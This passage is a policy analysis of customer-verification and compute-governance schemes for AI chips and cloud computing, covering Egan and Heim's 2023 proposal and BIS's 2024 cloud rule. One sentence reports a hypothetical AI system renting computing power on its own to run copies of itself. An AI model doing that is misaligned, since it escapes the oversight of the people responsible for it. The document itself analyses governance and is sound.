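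Foreign buyers may also dislike having an American company track equipment they own. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman asks whether the rest of the world can accept the risk, especially if the United States could also switch chips off remotely. The act doesn't require an off switch, but a buyer could reasonably worry that a later law will, and no technical design can remove that worry. Signal delay is less intrusive than the alternatives, since a government that objects to an American server timing a reply would probably object more to American inspectors in the building. A host government might be more comfortable if it received the same results, and Malaysia already plans to make data centers disclose their processor imports.

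Companies also fear losing sales. A reseller with a Malaysian office told Martin that the November license requirement imposed "an entirely new layer of compliance" on customers who had already passed its checks, but he said he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approved. If BIS approved verified sites faster, location checks could win back some of the business that licensing delays. The AI Diffusion Rule set a precedent by requiring companies seeking approval as national validated end users to be able to verify that their chips had stayed in the country. BIS abolished that program before anyone could see whether the condition worked.

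### What needs new hardware

Sellers could start the fuller customer reviews immediately, and BIS can already inspect sites where the host government agrees. The filing platform, the accredited auditors and the registry need no new technology, but BIS would have to write rules and find money and staff for them. A year seems optimistic for all three, because BIS has just given itself more time to process applications from chip designers.

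The tenth method, auditing rented computing power, needs to be adjusted for the November 2026 rule. Avellar and Grunewald, writing before the rule, proposed that cloud companies report twice a year how many calculations each customer had performed. BIS's new threshold instead depends on how much computing power a customer has available, so auditors would also need to know the largest number of chips each customer had at once. Cloud companies would have to share information to catch a customer that split its rentals among them. The researchers compare this to how banks share information about suspected fraud.

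Checking a chip's location by signal delay requires only a software update if the chip can sign its replies. Researchers have demonstrated a rudimentary version on the H100, so older chips may be able to use it if Nvidia chooses to support them. Better protection against someone taking a chip apart to copy its key will probably require new designs, as will chips that determine their own location and do not run in forbidden countries. Owners of installed chips would have no reason to replace them with chips that restrict where they can run.

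## Could the same duties govern access to AI compute more widely?

Export rules aim to keep advanced chips and their computing power away from certain countries. But a company in California or London that can lawfully buy all the chips it wants could also build a dangerous AI model. Some researchers therefore want customer checks to help governments oversee anyone who trains a very powerful model. These proposals are part of compute governance, the idea that governments can oversee AI development by overseeing the computing power it needs.

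### Egan and Heim's proposal

In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the United States require cloud companies to run know-your-customer schemes modeled on those of banks. They were mainly worried about "frontier" models, highly capable models that could be dangerous, for instance by helping non-experts design biological weapons.

The full checks would apply only to customers who used more than a set amount of computing power. Egan and Heim measured this as the total operations a customer's chips perform, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours on its bills. They suggested starting at about the amount needed to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold. Officials would revise it as training became more efficient or society became better at handling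 the risks.

A provider may not know in advance how much computing a customer will use, so Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Suppose the threshold were 10^26 operations, the figure in the AI Diffusion Rule, and a customer rented 20,000 H100s. Each chip performs up to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at peak speed the customer would get warnings after about 29 and 47 days and reach the threshold after about 58. If the customer still hadn't passed the checks by then, the provider would cut it off. Egan and Heim expected few customers to reach the threshold unexpectedly, because customers usually negotiate such large orders with a sales team.

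The customer would give the provider proof of incorporation, its directors' names, and its owners' birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identification numbers. The provider would check these against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and investigate anyone the customer sublet it to. It would also keep records of everyone it served or refused.

Providers would have to report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. A company might match because the source of its money was unclear, or because it wanted far more computing power than the leading models needed. Officials could order a provider to stop serving a customer that broke the rules.

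The researchers also mentioned that an AI system might someday try to rent computing power on its own behalf, for instance to run copies of itself. This would be harder if providers confirmed that a legitimate legal entity stood behind every large account.

### Why they focused on the cloud

Egan and Heim preferred the cloud because a provider can cut off a customer, whereas an exporter can't recall a shipped chip. They also pointed out that a foreign buyer can combine shipped chips into a large cluster that American officials never see.

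Since cloud access is easier to control, they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They thought a ban would cost American providers business and push China to develop its own technology or rent elsewhere. They would have required a license only when a provider wanted to supply more than the threshold to a company on the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has since gone further on China with a November 2026 rule that also covers companies that are not on any list, but the rule targets data centers in third countries. American cloud companies still have no general duty to identify their customers, who were the main subject of the 2023 proposal.

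### The 2024 cloud proposal

The US government has proposed similar duties for cloud providers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign customers of American cloud services, because foreign hackers had been renting American servers for attacks and moving on before investigators could trace them. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the department to also require reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined the two requirements.

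The identity checks would have applied to "infrastructure as a service" of any size, including free trials. The term covers any rental of processing, storage or network capacity on which customers run their own software. Each provider would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the identities of foreign customers and of any foreign person who substantially controlled a customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. Its procedures would have had to specify when it would refuse or close an account because it couldn't verify these identities.

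American customers would have had to supply the same information, but providers wouldn't have had to verify it unless a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold the service to a foreigner. A foreign customer could therefore have avoided verification by pretending to be American, and BIS asked the public whether the information would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones. The 2021 order dealt with foreign hackers, so it gave BIS little basis for checking everyone. Egan and Heim's scheme would have checked any customer above the threshold, including Americans, which makes more sense if the concern is the model rather than its developer's nationality.

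The training reports used the same definition of "knowledge" as the export rules. A provider had 15 days to report a transaction that resulted, or "could result", in the training of a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The provider would identify the customer and its owners, estimate the number of operations and give the expected start and finish dates. It would also describe how the customer protected the model's weights and list any thefts of weights in the previous four years. BIS left the size threshold for reports to later rules.

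Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to follow similar procedures, and their American suppliers would have had to stop supplying any that didn't. The definition of a provider excluded foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, so a customer could perhaps have avoided the checks by renting from one of them.

i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, filed comments asking the department to reconsider, and joined other associations in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* shows no later step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy, also lists the proposal as unfinished. BIS does not appear to have withdrawn it.

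President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, which removed the direct instruction to require training reports. The 2021 order is still in force, according to a March 2026 Federal Register notice that extended the underlying national emergency for another year. BIS could therefore still finish the identity-check requirement. This would help with a gap in the November 2026 rule, since a provider in Virginia would have to find out that a Beijing company was renting its chips, even though the rental could remain legal.

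### Proposals since 2025

Later proposals mostly give the checks a larger purpose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of what an AI safety treaty might contain, treats Egan and Heim's scheme as one of several ways to monitor computing power. Others include reports by chip sellers on who receives their chips and by cloud companies on how much computing power each developer uses.

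*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments let companies gather the computing power for the riskiest models only if they accept safety oversight. The computing threshold for oversight would rise over time so that the rules continued to affect only a few developers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes customer checks as part of a system that could pause AI development. Cloud companies would have to refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified users, and regulators would inspect the companies' records and usage logs.

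*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) extends the idea to inference, which means running a trained model. A cloud company would tell regulators when someone used more computing power to run a model than its developers had used to train it, by a set margin, unless that user was trusted or had permission.

All these proposals assume, to some degree, that the dangers require a lot of computing power, that providers can see who uses it, that a customer's identity helps in judging the risk, and that governments can do something useful with the information.

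### Do the dangers require a lot of computing power?

Training a new leading model takes a lot of compute, so a high threshold can catch the most advanced developers without affecting many others. But Egan and Heim acknowledged that some smaller, specialized models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They left these models out because a threshold low enough to include them would have burdened the industry and produced too much information to be useful.

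This problem gets worse over time because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. If regulators raise the threshold so that it always covers only the newest models, abilities that once worried them will become available below it. Raising it is acceptable if the main danger is an unexpected new ability, or if society has learned to cope with the older ones, but it is a poor policy if, say, help with biological weapons remains just as dangerous when ten times as many people can afford it.

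The premise is weaker still after training. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses an argument by a researcher named Alexander that highly capable open-weight models make controls on a few cloud companies partly obsolete, because users no longer need those companies. Officials could still learn from customer checks that a developer was training such a model, while there was time to discuss its release. But the checks would do very little to restrict someone who had already downloaded it.

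### Can providers see who uses it?

Cloud providers must count chip-hours to bill customers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that their existing records cover the main information regulators would need. But each provider sees only what customers rent from it. If the customer in the earlier example rented 2,000 H100s from each of ten providers, no provider would see more than a tenth of the threshold after 58 days, and none would send a warning.

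After the United States required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting their transactions to avoid the reports, a practice known as structuring. Buyers of AI compute could do the same, but splitting compute hampers training a large model much more than running finished copies of it.

Providers could catch some of this by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim suggested private set intersection, a technique that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. It should work against a customer that uses its own name everywhere, but shell companies with different names would not match unless the providers also compared their real owners.

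Providers also struggle to tell what a customer is doing. Training and inference can both keep thousands of chips busy, and some cloud services encrypt their customers' work so even the provider can't read it. The way a customer connects its chips gives some indication of what they are being used for. Software can classify workloads accurately when customers cooperate, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

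Inference also creates a problem of scale, because a service that runs models may receive huge numbers of small, automated requests, while a training customer is usually a large company with a long contract. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers monitoring for unusually heavy use, such as someone using a model to find security flaws in software, but suggests that misuse would not always be heavy enough to stand out. For this reason, the 2025 proposal to report inference that uses more compute than the model's training did would probably miss most criminals. It seems better suited to catching a company that gains new abilities by running a model on an enormous scale.

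A company that trains on its own chips has no cloud provider. Egan and Heim thought such companies might keep records under a similar scheme, but left the details for later research and expected that the government would need new legal authority. Chip sellers could fill part of the gap by reporting who buys large numbers of chips. Officials would then know which companies could train a leading model in-house, but not whether they were doing so.

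### Does identity predict misuse?

A customer's identity largely determines whether export controls apply, because the law restricts companies according to where they have their headquarters. Identity is a much weaker guide to whether someone will build a dangerous model. A famous company with honest directors could build one by accident, and a criminal could set up a start-up with flawless paperwork. Many companies in the chip smuggling cases supplied the documents their suppliers requested.

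The cloud company may also be checking the wrong person. If a criminal misuses a chatbot through its developer's website, the cloud company's customer is the developer. To identify the criminal, the developer would have to check its own users, which would affect millions of harmless people.

The Bureau of Industry and Security could not put a monetary value on its proposal's benefits, and some of the companies and groups that commented on an earlier notice had predicted that skilled hackers would get around any identity check. The most skilled probably would, but others would have to spend time and money on a false identity, and investigators would have a name or a payment record to start from. Identifying honest developers would also let officials know whom to ask about safety.

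*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that developers accept safety oversight as a condition of access to large amounts of computing power. Officials could then judge a developer's models and precautions, and identity checks would mainly stop a rejected developer from reapplying under another name.

### Could governments act on the reports?

A government can use such information. In the late 1990s, officials who were notified of a computer sale could require a license before the computer left.

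The 2024 proposal would have given officials less control. They might have learned of the 58-day training run in the example within about 15 days of its start. But they could have cut off foreign customers mainly through a "special measure" against people or countries linked to cyberattacks, and providers would have had at least 180 days to apply one, by which time the run would have been over for months. The proposal gave officials no comparable power over American developers.

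A government also needs staff who understand the reports they read. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the American bank reporting law from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. The Treasury office that now enforces the law had a 2024 budget of $229 million, including money for 350 staff, which is more than BIS's 2025 budget. A cloud scheme would cover far fewer companies than the banking rules, but its inspectors would need rarer skills.

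When a developer owns its chips, officials have no outside provider to instruct and would have to order the developer itself to stop. Once someone has copied a model's weights, ordering a cloud company to cut off a user may only lead that user to switch to another machine.

The case for cloud checks is therefore reasonably good if the aim is to find out who is training the largest new models on rented chips, but much weaker if the aim is to prevent misuse of existing models.

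### Choosing the rules

Anyone designing such a scheme has to make several choices that export and banking regulators have already made for their own purposes. The table also includes the 2024 cloud proposal.

| Choice | Export rules for advanced chips | Bank rules | 2024 cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check? | A red flag, or supplying a foreign data center | Opening an account | Opening an account, or learning of a large training run |
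| Is there a size threshold? | 12,000,000 TPP for computing power rented to restricted-country companies | None for identity checks, $10,000 a day for some reports | None for identity checks, and one to be set later for training reports |
| Who bears the doubt? | Often the government, but the seller if a data center won't explain its checks | The bank | The provider, for foreign customers |
| How many layers deep? | The buyer's ultimate parent, and a data center's customers and their owners | The customer and its main owners | The customer and its main owners, plus resellers' customers |
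| Is there a safe harbor? | No general one, since BIS abandoned its 2004 proposal, though sellers can apply for a license | Protection from lawsuits over reports of suspicious activity | Exemption for providers with an approved program against abuse |
| What does the government tell the company? | Lists of restricted parties, red flags and some private warnings | Sanctions lists and high-risk countries | Any foreign people or countries under special measures |

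Full bank-style checks would make little sense for a student renting one processor for an afternoon. Egan and Heim suggested light identity checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones for those above the training threshold. That seems sensible, since a developer spending tens of millions of dollars can afford to prove who it is.

The export rules reach furthest down the chain of customers because they are meant to stop a particular group of companies from getting computing power through someone else. A scheme to control dangerous AI might need less information about distant customers. It would need to establish who controls the training run and who will hold the finished weights, and a cloud company can ask the developer directly about both.

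Information from the government may matter more than any questionnaire. Megaspeed could keep buying from other suppliers after Nvidia had privately stopped selling to it, and a suspicious cloud customer could likewise move to another provider. Officials could privately warn the few providers able to host a very large training run. The exemption in the 2024 proposal offers providers something in return, but it rewards a good program and, unlike the export safe harbor of 2004, would not have cleared a doubtful customer.

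### Privacy

Some objections to customer checks treat them as surveillance. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites a 2024 analysis by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, which judged the checks incompatible with other regulation, including privacy rules. But banks identify their customers even in countries with strict privacy laws, so identity checks can't be incompatible with those laws in principle. A cloud scheme would still need a justification for the data it collects, and the 2024 proposal would have covered a lot of data, including the internet addresses used by every customer, however small.

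The 2023 proposal would have collected more about far fewer people, and its thresholds did not require access to a customer's code or data. Monitoring what customers are doing would be much more intrusive, and some have suggested building that ability into the chips. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that this would put a government-mandated security weakness in all advanced AI hardware, or at worst a way for officials to watch everything it computes. The objection is strong against monitoring inside the chip but weak against asking who rents 20,000 chips.

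The same paper also calls it senseless to deny computing power to the domestic economy, and considers compute governance unsuitable for general oversight of American AI developers. A requirement to identify large customers would not deny computing power to those who comply, but a scheme that pauses or licenses training would. People who accept the identification requirement may reasonably worry that the government will later use its records to pause or license training.

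### Competition and small providers

If the United States acted alone, some customers would move to foreign cloud companies that ask fewer questions. Egan and Heim recommended agreeing on common standards with countries that have many data centers, and eventually creating an organization like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. Chip exports would give the United States some leverage, since many foreign providers depend on American hardware.

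International checks would also need ways to confirm that providers were following the rules. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that governments could test verification methods on chip exports and later use those that work to monitor agreements on AI safety. This is one of the better reasons to do export checks carefully, even if the export rules change.

Competing providers that exchange customer information might use it to fix prices or divide the market, and American antitrust law may forbid some exchanges. Egan and Heim wanted the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance on such exchanges, as the agencies had done for sharing information on cyberattacks.

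The cost depends heavily on the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that its 2024 proposal would cost American companies a total of between $270,672 and about $171 million a year. The range is wide because BIS didn't know how many of 1,812 telecommunications resellers also sold cloud services. BIS thought that four large companies dominated the market, but it refused to exempt small ones because hackers could use those instead.

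Judging by BIS's figures, small companies would probably have paid more per customer. BIS estimated that identifying a new customer would take about 20 minutes and cost $39, which seems low for a foreign company with several owners. A provider would also have spent at least $4,872 a year on updating its procedures and $1,729 on certifying them. The total would be about $105 per account for a provider with 100 new accounts a year, and about $46 for one with 1,000 new accounts and the same fixed costs.

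A high computing threshold would avoid most of this expense, because a small provider doesn't have enough chips for a customer to reach 10^26 operations in a reasonable time. But a customer could divide a workload and hide parts of it with small providers. Asking these providers only to report unusually large customers, perhaps those renting more than 1,000 advanced chips, would cost much less than full identity checks on every customer and would still help officials add up the parts.
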